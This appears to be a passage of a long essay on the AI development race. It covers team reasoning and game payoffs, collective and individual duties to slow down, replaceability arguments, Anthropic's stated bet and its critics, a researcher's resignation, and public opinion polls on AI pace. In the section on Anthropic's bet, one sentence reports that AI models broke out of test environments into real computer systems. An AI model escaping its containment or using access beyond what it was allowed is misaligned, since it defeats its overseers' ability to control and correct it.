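| Chance that each player reasons as a team member (w) | Expected total under the careful plan | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
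| 25% | 3.4 | Rush |
| 50% | 3.5 | Rush |
| 67% | 4.0 | Either |
| 80% | 4.6 | Be careful |
| 100% | 6.0 | Be careful |

Below the threshold, a person who cares about the pair and reasons perfectly as a member of it should still rush, because being careful alone harms the pair more than both rushing does. Whether thinking as "we" favors restraint therefore depends on how likely the other player is to think the same way.

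The threshold also depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for being careful alone were 1 instead of −2, the total when only one side is careful would be 5, more than the 4 when both rush. The expected total under the careful plan would then be 4 + 2w, so a team reasoner should be careful however small w is.

### Is this only a change of payoffs?

The game theorist Ken Binmore objects that cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can come only from "a wrong analysis of the wrong game," as Gold and Sugden quote him. Payoffs are supposed to include everything that matters to a player's choice, so a player who chooses to be careful must care about something missing from the payoff table, such as the other player's welfare.

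But changing the payoffs may not be enough. Suppose that each player in the worked example cares only about the average payoff of the two. The table becomes:

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A rushes** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The players no longer disagree about anything, but it is still an equilibrium for both to rush. If A expects B to rush, A does best to rush too, since that raises the average from 1 to 2. The players now face a version of Hi-Lo, so even two perfectly unselfish players can both rush. Gold and Sugden use a similar example to argue that team reasoning changes who is acting as well as what the players value.

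They add that the usual ways of changing payoffs cannot explain why people choose High in Hi-Lo itself. A dislike of inequality makes no difference, because both players always get the same amount. A wish to return kindness makes no difference either, because if one player chooses Low, the kindest thing the other can do is choose Low too.

This reply works best for Hi-Lo. In a prisoner's dilemma, an observer usually cannot tell whether someone cooperated because they reasoned as a team member or just because they cared about the other player and expected cooperation in return. Binmore's explanation may be right in many of those cases, even though it cannot account for Hi-Lo.

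The theory must also specify what the group wants. The lecture slides Philosophical Behavioural Science quote Bacharach's example of a lifeboat, in which everyone wants to reach land as quickly as possible, so that is the group's objective. When members' interests conflict, the theory needs a rule for weighing them. Many writers use the average payoff, which in the worked example is equivalent to the total. That rule allows a group to sacrifice one member if the others gain enough.

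### Free riders and assurance

Sacrifice is a serious problem when people can't be sure what their partners will do. In the worked example, a careful person expects a personal payoff of 3w − 2(1 − w), or 5w − 2. If w is 70 percent, that is 1.5, which is less than the 2 each side would get if both rushed. Someone who rushes against the same partner expects 3.4. The careful plan gives the pair a better result on average, but the people who don't follow it get the gain.

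Gold and Sugden describe a starker case, in which the total payoff is higher when one side is careful than when both rush. A team reasoner of Bacharach's kind should then be careful even if the other player is almost certain to free-ride. A utilitarian, who cares about the total, might accept this. The philosopher Donald Regan, who proposed an early form of team reasoning in 1980, told people to cooperate with whoever else was cooperating and to do as much good as possible given how the rest behaved. A government could hardly recommend being careful alone to citizens who would bear the loss.

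Sugden's version avoids much of this problem. In *The Logic of Team Reasoning* (2003), he describes people who each accept a principle of acting as a team member when they have assurance that the others accept it too. Gold and Sugden compare this to a treaty that takes effect only once enough countries have ratified it. A country that ratifies early is committed but doesn't have to act until enough others join. Members who lack assurance can therefore accept the principle without exposing themselves to free riders.

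In Sugden's (2014) *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit*, team members also pursue their common interests rather than maximizing a shared payoff function. Gold explains that he proposes measuring each member's benefit against what that member could guarantee alone. In the worked example, a player can guarantee 2 by rushing. If careful players must expect at least that much, w has to be at least 80 percent, rather than two-thirds.

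Sugden has to explain where assurance comes from, because members who all accept the principle could wait forever for one another to act on it. Roth (2014) argues that if team reasoning is truly different from individual reasoning, members must expect one another to be team reasoners without basing that expectation on evidence in the usual way. It is hard to see why such an expectation would be rational.

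Sugden answers that people can learn from experience whether others accept a practice. If strangers in a town usually give directions when asked, each resident has reason to think that the others accept the practice. In Hi-Lo, such evidence makes team reasoning less necessary, because a player who has seen others choose High can choose it as a best reply. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, evidence that the other player will be careful makes care rational only for someone who reasons as part of a team or values something besides their own payoff.

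People can also assure each other publicly. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues that people form a group by openly exchanging commitments, which they are then obliged to keep. For Bacharach, a question such as "Would you like to dance?" can make another person start to think in terms of "we." The worked example assumes that each player comes to reason as a team member independently of the other. If a public exchange instead ensures that either both do so or neither does, nobody is careful alone, and the expected total becomes 6w + 4(1 − w), or 4 + 2w. The careful plan is then better at any w above zero.

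### What people do

People do very well at Hi-Lo. Gold and Sugden report that the economist Nicholas Bardsley gave 56 Dutch students two versions of the game. High paid ten times as much as Low in one version and only a ninth more in the other. In each version, 54 of the 56 students chose High.

In one-shot prisoner's dilemmas played anonymously for money, 40 to 50 percent of players typically cooperate, according to David Sally's review of experiments from 1958 to 1992. Bacharach's theory can explain this split, since the "we" frame would come to mind for some players and not for others. These rates are at best a rough guide to w, because the stakes and payoffs were different and players may have cooperated for other reasons. If w were 40 to 50 percent, it would be well below two-thirds, and the careful plan in the worked example would fail.

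Altruism is one such reason. Identifying with a group tends to make people like its members more and expect more cooperation from them. Gold points out that either effect could produce cooperation without team reasoning, and that researchers have no clear way to separate the three explanations in a prisoner's dilemma. They have therefore relied more on games in which players only need to coordinate.

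High scores in Hi-Lo don't settle the matter either, because cognitive hierarchy theory, a rival explanation, makes the same prediction. It assumes that people reason as individuals but think only a few steps ahead. The simplest players might choose at random. Players who think one step further expect this and choose High, since getting 2 half the time is better than getting 1 half the time. Players who think two steps further also choose High. Researchers have not found anyone who reasons further than this.

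To tell the explanations apart, researchers make coordination harder. Bacharach and Gerardo Guerra did this by drawing players' attention to a low-paying option. An experimenter might call that option "rose" and tell players that most people had chosen it before. If players choose High only because its larger payoff stands out, such a label could draw them away from it. Researchers could then test whether encouraging players to think as a group brings them back to High. The pilot study was small and gave team reasoning modest support.

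Four other experiments compared team reasoning with cognitive hierarchy theory, two with more options for players and two with unequal payoffs. Their results were mixed, and Gold thinks they are hard to explain with a single theory. Andrew Colman and colleagues ran a separate series of experiments using games like the prisoner's dilemma, but Sugden pointed out in 2008 that cognitive hierarchy theory would also predict how those players behaved. The experiments are consistent with some people reasoning as teams some of the time, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how often.

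### Which group is "we"?

Even people who accept team reasoning must decide which team they are on. The philosopher Susan Hurley thought they should choose whichever group would best achieve their goals. But a person's goals as an American may differ from their goals as a human being, and she doesn't settle which should guide the choice. Bacharach and Sugden hold that every goal belongs to some agent, whether a person or a group, so there is no neutral standpoint from which to choose. Elizabeth Anderson argues that morality requires people to identify with a community that includes all their other groups, but admits she cannot show that rationality requires it. Gold found "little or nothing" in the research on which of several groups a person will identify with.

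The choice of group makes a large difference. Suppose A and B in the worked example are countries, and each country's leaders reason as members of some "we."

| Who "we" are | What "we" want | What A should do |
|---|---|---|
| The people of country A | The best result for A | Rush, whatever B does |
| The people of both countries | The highest total for A and B | Be careful if w is above 2/3 |
| Humanity, if outsiders lose 1 for each country that rushes | The highest total for everyone | Be careful if w is above 1/3 |

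The payoffs to the two countries are the same in every row. The threshold is lower in the last row because outsiders' losses reduce the total by 2 when both countries rush and by 1 when one does. The outsiders make no choices in this game, so the group whose welfare counts is larger than the team that acts. Bacharach's theory allows for this, and a human "we" in AI would usually include such outsiders.

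Appealing to a national "we" can therefore make a race harder to stop. It can resolve an each-we dilemma inside a country by persuading companies and citizens to give up private advantages for it. But the country then acts as a single player against its rival, and the dilemma reappears between the two. Parfit's dutiful representatives would be in this position. Even within a national team, an American company that gives up profits for the national effort needs assurance that other American companies will do their part.

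Citizens of one country can usually rely on shared laws and long experience of one another. Rival governments have less to rely on, so a speaker who says that "we," humanity, should slow down has to give the people who would slow down some reason to expect the other side to reason the same way. Without it, a country that is careful for humanity's sake may get −2 while its rival gets 4. Their total of 2 is less than if both had rushed. Someone who says that "we," the nation, must race doesn't need that assurance, since rushing is better for the nation in this game whatever the rival does. But that argument depends on the payoffs, and it fails if the risk of losing control of AI makes rushing worse for the nation too.

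## What does "we should slow down" require of one company or one person?

"We should slow down" may be true of two rivals as a pair even if neither should slow down alone. In the worked example of team reasoning, the pair does best if both are careful, but if one side is certain that its rival will rush, being careful alone makes the total worse.

Philosophers use the term "collective obligation" for a duty that falls on a group rather than on its members individually. They disagree about which groups can have such duties, and about what duties the members have if their group can't.

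### Which groups can have duties?

In *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970), the philosopher Virginia Held imagined strangers in a subway car who watch one passenger beat and strangle another. Several of them together could stop the attacker. Held argued that the strangers are responsible as a group for doing nothing, because any reasonable person could see that they should act. In another of her cases, passers-by find a man trapped in a collapsed building and can't agree on how to free him. No plan is obviously right, so she didn't blame them for failing to follow one, but she thought they could be responsible for failing to form a group that could decide.

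The AI case is more like the collapsed building than the subway car, because people who want slower development disagree about how to bring it about. But billions of people can't talk it over on the spot like the passers-by at the building.

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that a group is an agent in its own right only if it forms beliefs and goals, keeps them reasonably consistent, and acts on them. Voting alone doesn't guarantee consistency. Suppose three directors agree that their company should stop work on a model if, and only if, the model is dangerous and stopping would make people safer.

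| | Is the model dangerous? | Would stopping make people safer? | Should the company stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Director A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Director B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Director C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reason for stopping has majority support among the company's three directors, yet two of them vote against stopping. The company needs a rule for cases like this, such as voting on the reasons and accepting whatever follows from them. Under that rule, it would stop. A group with such a procedure can therefore reach a judgment that most of its members don't share.

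List and Pettit argue that people can hold a group responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge its options, and controls which one it takes. A company with a board and a state with a government usually meet these conditions. OpenAI can decide to delay a model, and the United States can pass a law against releasing it. The AI industry as a whole and humanity have no shared procedure for making such decisions.

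Stephanie Collins concludes in *Group Duties* (2019) that only groups with a decision procedure can have duties. In her view, people in an unorganized group can still have individual duties, sometimes including a duty to work toward an organization that could take on the larger task. Anne Schwenkenbecher argues instead, in *Getting Our Act Together* (2021), that several people can hold an obligation jointly without any organization, as when two strangers can save someone only by working together. On her account, which draws on team reasoning, the strangers share the obligation when each has good reason to ask what "we" can do.

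Their disagreement matters for the frontier developers, which are few enough to talk to one another. If slowing down is right, Schwenkenbecher's view suggests that the developers may already share an obligation to do it. On Collins's view, each would instead have a duty to help set up a body that could make the decision. The two philosophers disagree less about humanity as a whole. In a 2013 article, Schwenkenbecher argued that all the people on Earth can't jointly have a duty to limit climate change, because they can't act jointly.

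Someone who can't slow AI down can still help create the missing organization. A company can offer to slow down if named rivals do the same, and help design inspections to check whether they have. Employees can press their company from inside, since Collins holds that members of an organized group should use their roles to help it do its duty.

In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of AI development so that safety work can keep up. As thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the employees were asking for a way to coordinate later, not for slower development now. Signing fits the duty that Collins describes, but it left the signers free to continue the same work.

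### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

People who doubt that their own restraint would help often argue from replaceability: taking part in something harmful makes little difference, because someone else would do it anyway. Jonathan Glover examined this argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons, knowing that someone equally able would otherwise fill it. Glover judged acts mainly by their consequences, so he took the argument seriously. But he thought that people who use it tend to overlook side effects, such as the influence of their example on others.

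A related excuse is that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Glover imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one villager's lunch, each has clearly done harm. If each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice what any one bandit took, but the villagers all go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is still responsible for a hundredth of the harm to every villager. By the same reasoning, one engineer among a thousand can't count their share of the harm as zero.

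In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argued that it is a mistake in "moral mathematics" to consider only the effects of a single act. If two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot would have killed, each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit replied that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Similarly, each of five AI developers may be right that stopping alone would change little because the other four would continue, but it would change a great deal if all five stopped.

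Another mistake is to ignore small chances when the stakes are very high. Suppose one company's restraint would lower the risk of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, that would save eight million lives on average.

Even when a replacement is likely, abstaining can prevent some of the harm. Let the harm from a developer's work be 1. Suppose that if the developer abstains, a replacement appears with probability 0.9 and does 0.9 times as much harm. The expected harm is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so abstaining prevents 0.19. In general, abstaining prevents 1 − pr, where p is the probability of a replacement and r is the replacement's harm relative to the original developer's. If p stays at 0.9, abstaining prevents less harm as r increases.

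| Replacement's harm (r) | Harm prevented by abstaining |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 1.11 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.35 |

Suppose that a careful developer that abstains would be replaced with probability p, and that the replacement would do r times as much harm. Abstaining increases expected harm only if r is above 1/p. If the developer expects to be replaced nine times out of ten, that threshold is about 1.11, so the developer must do less than 90 percent of the harm its replacement would do. Otherwise, reducing harm gives it no reason to take part.

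This formula leaves out the developer's effect on everyone else's speed. Suppose the developer's arrival makes established developers hurry, which adds 0.2 to the total harm. Abstaining then prevents 0.39 if a replacement would not make them hurry, but only 0.21 if it would make them hurry just as much. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra competitors also tended to make the race more dangerous by narrowing the gap between the top two.

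The effect on speed is easy to miss because people borrow the replaceability argument from the job market. An employer usually hires someone else when an applicant turns down a job, but if nobody founds a fourth company, there may be only three. The argument also leaves out time, since a replacement that needs a year to catch up gives safety researchers another year to prepare, even if it ends up doing the same work.

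### Anthropic's bet

Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, builds AI even though it believes AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the values Anthropic wants its AI model, Claude, to have, calls this "a calculated bet." It argues that if powerful AI is "coming regardless," safety-focused companies should be at the frontier instead of leaving that position to less careful developers. It adds that commercial success allows Anthropic to do research on frontier models and to influence policy and industry norms.

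This goes beyond the ordinary replaceability argument, because Anthropic claims that its presence makes things better. For that to be true, r in the calculation above would have to be well above 1. The company also doesn't use its rivals as an excuse. It writes that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, but that "we take full responsibility for our actions regardless."

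Anthropic's bet assumes that powerful AI is coming regardless. It may well be coming regardless of what Anthropic does alone, but that doesn't mean it is coming regardless of what all the frontier developers do or what governments require. Anthropic can also affect what the other developers do. thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology* criticizes Amodei, the company's head, for stating flatly that others will go ahead and for ruling out most attempts to change this.

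Anthropic had made a fuller case for working at the frontier in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It argued that the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It expected that, if future models are very dangerous, only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of the danger. It acknowledged that such research might speed up the release of dangerous technology. The company reported that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

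In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 statement, Matuschak objected that the company had said nothing about incentives. Its founders, funders and staff would all have strong reasons to go faster, and it hadn't explained why they would resist. It also hadn't explained how its actions would affect other developers, or whether those developers would pay attention to its safety research.

Defenders of Anthropic reply that a careful competitor can raise standards by getting companies to compete on safety. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* calls this "race to the top" half of the company's founding thesis, and argues that it conflicts with what Anthropic has become. The company raised $124 million in a 2021 funding round and $3.5 billion in another in early 2025. Investors who put in that much will expect it to keep selling better models.

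There is some evidence of restraint, but less evidence that it has spread. Anthropic held back once by keeping the first Claude private, but this does not show that anyone followed. Amodei writes that the company has also argued for transparency laws, limits on chip exports and the collection of data on AI's effects on jobs, and he concedes that these measures "are not enough." A rival adopting a costly safeguard because Anthropic had done so first would be better evidence that restraint spreads. The promises that company heads made to one another in September 2026 may eventually provide an example.

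rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, makes the case against. Amodei once said on a podcast that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or trying to build much bigger models than other organizations. In 2024, Anthropic nevertheless released Claude 3, which it presented as better than OpenAI's GPT-4. In September 2026, after the leading companies had agreed on the need for slower progress, Anthropic and OpenAI both released models that seemed to outperform their earlier ones.

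rahulxyz says that since 2023 the companies have done "approximately zero things" that resemble slowing down. That is an exaggeration. According to Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, both companies paused some evaluations in the summer of 2026 while they added safeguards. But they did so only after their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

In June 2026, Anthropic said that slowing down AI's ability to improve itself would be good, but that everyone could be less safe if "the least cautious actors" caught up. In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, Olson calls the company's reasoning circular and impossible to disprove. She asks why explosive self-improvement would be any safer if it began at Anthropic.

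The bet would be easier to test if Anthropic said in advance what would make it stop. It partly did so in 2023, when it said that if AI safety proved unsolvable, it would sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. But it also warned that the signs of this might be "sudden and hard to spot," which leaves much to the company's judgment.

### Why don't the company heads just agree?

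Anthropic would have less need for its bet if the leading developers agreed to slow down together. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks what is stopping them. She names four company heads who say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk: Altman, Amodei, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They are rich, powerful and clever, and one has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiating alliances. Grace thinks they could probably work out verification and enforcement if they really wanted a mutual pause. They would also need China's leader to agree, and she asks whether they have no way to reach him or nothing to offer him.

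Her question is a good test of what unorganized groups owe. The four resemble Held's passers-by much more than humanity does, because they can talk to one another and could set up a procedure for deciding. They therefore have a duty to help create the missing organization, if anyone does.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that AI company leaders believe their own warnings, because they were giving the same ones before they had AI companies. Independent experts are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties, more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

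A company head can sincerely fear AI and still not want a mutual pause, because he fears a rival's victory even more or is too confident of winning. If each of the four thought he had a 40 percent chance of coming first, their estimates would add up to 160 percent, and some of them would be turning down a pause because of an advantage they didn't have.

The heads may also have less power than Grace supposes. Chief executives depend on investors and staff who expect progress, and one who stopped might lose their job or see researchers leave for a rival. This explains why none of them stops alone better than it explains why they don't all propose a pause together.

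Critics have asked the companies simply to stop. "It is their company. They could just stop," a former Microsoft executive wrote, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. In July, Fortune (2026) cited experts who said that no company can credibly slow down alone, and that the companies want neutral, government-backed checks that hold them all to the same rules. That is a reasonable reply to a demand that one company stop, but it doesn't explain why a company wouldn't offer to stop if the others did, since it would lose little ground if they refused.

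The strongest reply to Grace is that four people are not enough. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta isn't among them, and The Next Web reported that he considers tight control of AI to be "abandoning our values." The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American developers paced themselves. A pause among the four companies might last only until Meta or a Chinese developer caught up. The four could still agree to a short pause, or to one that ends if an outsider gets too close, and use the time to bring others in.

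### One researcher's refusal

Jacob Coxon stopped on his own when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months there. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before he would have earned his first equity in the company. He still held equity in OpenAI. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners."

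Coxon said Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but believe "no one else will act responsibly," according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*. That belief is roughly Anthropic's own reason for taking part, and Coxon called acting on it a "hubristic gamble."

His departure probably did little to slow Anthropic's technical work. He worked on pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and the company can hire another researcher to do that. He was harder to replace as someone publicly urging other researchers to call for different conditions instead of keeping quiet because "it's happening anyway." Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that he was optimistic about coordination, though he thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

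Huamani reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders had already called for regulation, so Coxon may have influenced the timing of the bill more than he changed the senator's mind.

Coxon's post reached more than 100 million views within days. In September, Fortune (2026) compared this with two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 made nearly the same argument and drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. A researcher considering resigning can't count on a large audience, and attention alone doesn't slow a company down.

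Other worried employees have stayed. Olson reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, responded to Coxon by putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. The replaceability argument can favor staying in a job like his, because a less careful successor could do more harm. The argument is less convincing for someone whose work mainly makes models more capable. In either job, staying helps only if the employee does something a less worried replacement wouldn't, such as objecting to a release or refusing to approve an unsafe test.

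## Who may speak for a nation or for humanity?

A representative claim is a claim to speak or stand for a group, whether or not the group chose the speaker. Jacob Coxon made one on behalf of billions of people who had never heard of him when he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives." Dario Amodei makes one when he explains what the world's democracies should do about AI, and so does an American official who says what the country wants.

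### Three accounts of speaking for others

In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff asked whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. One of her examples is from Panama, where the ruler, Manuel Noriega, overturned an election in 1989. President George H. W. Bush announced that the Panamanian people had spoken and wanted Noriega out, and he went on to plan an invasion. Bush may well have been right about how Panamanians voted, but their votes did not show that they wanted American troops to remove Noriega.

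In another example, a novelist wrote in the first person as if she were a Native Canadian woman. At a 1988 book fair in Montreal, a group of Native Canadian writers asked her to "move over" because her books were disempowering Native authors, and she agreed.

Alcoff thinks people can sometimes speak for others, but she recommends that they examine why they want to, in case they are trying to dominate others. She also recommends that they remain answerable to the people they speak for, consider how their words affect those people, and consider how their own position changes what their words mean. For example, "We must stay ahead of China" means something different coming from a resident of Taiwan than from the head of a company seeking a military contract.

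The political theorist Michael Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, treats representation as something people claim, rather than a fact that an election creates. The maker of a claim tells an audience that a subject stands for a group. Saward distinguishes the actual group (the referent) from the maker's picture of it (the object).

Suppose the head of an AI company tells Congress that his company is defending the democracies. He is the maker of the claim, his company is the subject, and Congress is the audience. The object is his picture of the democracies, perhaps as nations that want their companies to win a race. The referent is the people who live in those democracies, many of whom may not see themselves that way.

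People who hear someone claim to speak for them can do what Saward calls "reading back," which means turning the claim against its maker by asking, "who are you to tell me what I want?" Politicians face this too. In the 2005 British election, the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed the public as deeply concerned about immigration, and much of the public didn't accept that description. In Saward's view, elected politicians make a new claim every time they speak for their voters, and winning an election doesn't guarantee that voters will accept it.

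It is less clear who decides whether a claim to speak for others succeeds. Saward, in *Making Representations*, leaves the decision to the appropriate constituents and says that political theorists should not make it for them. But Wilker, in *Normative Perspectives on Audience-Based Evaluation of Representation*, notes that the "audience" in Saward's approach can be the group itself, the whole electorate or the politicians who make decisions. The head of an AI company might convince Congress that he speaks for the democracies even if nobody in France or Japan has heard the claim. That would show that he has influence in Washington, but not that the French or Japanese agree with him.

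Wendy Salkin (2024), in *Speaking for Others*, studies people who speak for a group without being elected or appointed through a regular procedure. She argues that an audience gives them this role by treating them as the group's voice. For example, a resident who makes a personal complaint at a city council meeting may become the neighborhood's representative because the council takes the complaint as everyone's. Townsend and Lupin (2021), in *Representation and Epistemic Violence*, describe people who do their best to disown the role but are still treated as their group's voice.

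These representatives have influence, but voters can't remove them. Salkin therefore argues that they have a duty to consult the people they speak for, be open with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate their dissent. She developed these duties for representatives of oppressed or marginalized groups, so they may not apply in full to someone who speaks for a rich country. But a large part of the reason for them still applies, since voters can't remove a company head or a campaigner either.

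A group's permission gives its representative powers that an audience's recognition can't, including the power to make concessions. In 1895, the Black educator Booker T. Washington told an audience in Atlanta that agitating for social equality was "the extremest folly," and he pledged Black Americans' patient help to white southerners. Many white listeners gladly accepted him as a spokesman. But he made these concessions on behalf of millions of people who had never formally chosen him, and W. E. B. Du Bois was among those who came to criticize him repeatedly.

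Salkin argues that audiences have duties too. Before treating people as a group's voice, an audience should have good reason to think that those people know enough, are willing to speak for the group, and have or would have its permission. A Senate committee that asks four AI executives what America needs is partly responsible if the country ends up with an answer that reflects only their companies' views.

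### A company head, an official and a campaigner

These accounts suggest three questions to ask about anyone who says "we." Did the group authorize the speaker? Can its members object in a way that has consequences? Does the speaker face the same risks as the members and stand to gain about as much?

No democracy authorized Amodei to propose a coalition on its behalf. His authority to run Anthropic comes from the company. Americans who object can press Congress to regulate Anthropic, while Germans and South Koreans can ask their governments to restrict its products but have little say over what it builds. An AI catastrophe would kill him along with everyone else, but if Anthropic succeeds, he and its other owners stand to gain far more than most people in the democracies.

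An elected official does better on the first two questions. American voters chose President Trump, and they can vote against his party, challenge his policies in court and criticize him in the press. But they voted on many issues at once, so the result is weak evidence of what they want done about AI. Officials also differ in whom they can claim to speak for. House Speaker Mike Johnson answers to the voters of one Louisiana district and to the members of the House, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was appointed rather than elected. Officials share the dangers of a lost war or an uncontrolled AI with their country, but they may also gain politically from looking tough on a rival.

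The same questions apply to a Chinese official who says "we" on behalf of China. Because the country holds no competitive national elections, the official has a weaker claim to authorization. The government also censors critics, which makes it harder for people to voice disagreement. Most Chinese people may still support the policy.

A campaigner who says "we" for humanity is authorized only by some supporters. People can contradict Coxon but can't remove him from the role. He shares the risk he warns about. He also gave up equity when he left Anthropic, so it is hard to argue that he warned people for the money. Yet campaigners can have different interests from the people they speak for. If slower AI means slower medical research, a healthy young campaigner loses less than someone waiting for a treatment.

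Whether someone may speak for a nation or for humanity is a separate question from whether they are right about AI. Amodei's coalition could be a good idea even though nobody asked him to propose it, and an elected president can be mistaken. A speaker's authority to represent others affects only how much weight to give the word "we" when the speaker uses it as a reason to agree.

### Do the people spoken for agree?

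When a group hasn't authorized anyone to speak for it, opinion polls can provide some evidence of what its members think. In 2015 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented himself as the emissary of "the entire Jewish people" when he opposed a nuclear deal with Iran. As Salkin recounts, the essayist David Harris Gershon replied that 52 percent of American Jews favored President Obama's diplomacy with Iran. A poll like this can refute a claim to speak for everyone, but it doesn't give the other side permission to speak for the 52 percent.

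Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) covers public opinion on leading in AI. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) and Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) report polls about the speed of AI development. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes two surveys by his polling firm, Change Research, that made voters choose between safety rules and competitiveness.

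| Poll | Date and sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28, 2026; 3,488 adults | How important is it for the US to be "the world's leader in developing" AI? | Extremely or very 43%, somewhat 34%, not too or not at all 22% |
| Economist/YouGov | May 2026 | Is the pace of AI development too fast? | Too fast 71% |
| Axios Harris | 2025 | Should companies go slowly and "get it right the first time," even if that delays breakthroughs, or go quickly, even at the price of mistakes? | Slowly 77%, quickly 23% |
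| Change Research | April 3–7, 2026; 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if the US might cede its lead to China? | A majority for stricter rules |
| Change Research | March 23–28, 2025; 2,299 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if American companies become less competitive? | A majority for stricter rules |

Supporters of racing and supporters of restraint can each cite polls in which a majority of Americans agree with them. In the Pew poll, 77 percent thought it at least somewhat important for the United States to lead, and in the Axios Harris poll, also 77 percent preferred slow development. If both figures were true of the same population, at least 54 percent of Americans would hold both views. In the 2025 Change Research survey, a majority wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, and a majority also wanted stricter rules at home.

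An official is therefore justified in saying that Americans want to lead in AI. But adding that they want to lead at the expense of safety rules repeats Bush's mistake about Panama, which was to treat agreement with a goal as agreement with every means to it. Campaigners can make the same mistake if they treat support for stricter rules as support for stopping work on AI, since people who want stricter rules may have tests and inspections in mind. The questions in these polls are also about AI in general, which many people know mainly through chatbots, so the answers are little evidence of whether the public would accept the building of superintelligence.

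The wording of a question can change the answer. The Axios Harris poll pairs going slowly with getting it right and going quickly with making mistakes, so it is hardly surprising that most people chose to go slowly. The question also leaves out China, which a defender of racing could fairly call the main reason to hurry.

An older survey by America's New Majority Project, a polling group, asked people about the speed of AI development, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, and then asked again. The second time, 33 percent preferred policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, which the group calls "a 14% increase." Support had been 19 percent before if the group means percentage points, or about 29 percent if it means a relative increase. In either case, support rose after people considered the threat from China, but two-thirds of them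 still didn't choose speed.

The two Change Research questions also differ in whom stricter rules could hurt. In the 2025 version, American companies become less competitive, while in the 2026 version the United States may lose its lead to China. Arguments for racing often use "we" for both the companies and the country without distinguishing them. A majority favored stricter rules despite the stated downside in both surveys, and in 2026 more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it. The surveys took place a year apart, however, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the wording.

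Polls about a joint slowdown by the US and China could be hard to interpret, because someone who opposes an agreement may want AI to go faster, or may want both countries to slow down but expect China to cheat. In the New Majority survey, 74 percent of Americans, including 66 percent of Democrats, didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. A good survey would have to ask separately whether people want a joint slowdown and whether they trust China to comply.

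Americans also disagree considerably about how important it is for their country to lead in AI. Only 26 percent of adults under 30 told Pew Research Center that an American lead was extremely or very important, compared with 56 percent of those 65 and older. The figure was 54 percent among Republicans and 34 percent among Democrats. An official who says "we must win" is thus expressing a view much more common among older adults and Republicans than among the young, who will probably live with the result longest.

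Some respondents may also have been mistaken about who was ahead. In the same poll, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, and a third weren't sure. Someone who believes America is behind may support seeking a lead as a way to catch up, and might be more willing to slow down after learning that American companies were ahead.

The public may also want restraint without having decided who should impose it. Fox News reported that registered voters in a late-2025 poll wanted to go slow on AI but didn't know who should steer its development. The result gives some support to the goal of restraint, but very little to any particular campaigner's claim to speak for the public.

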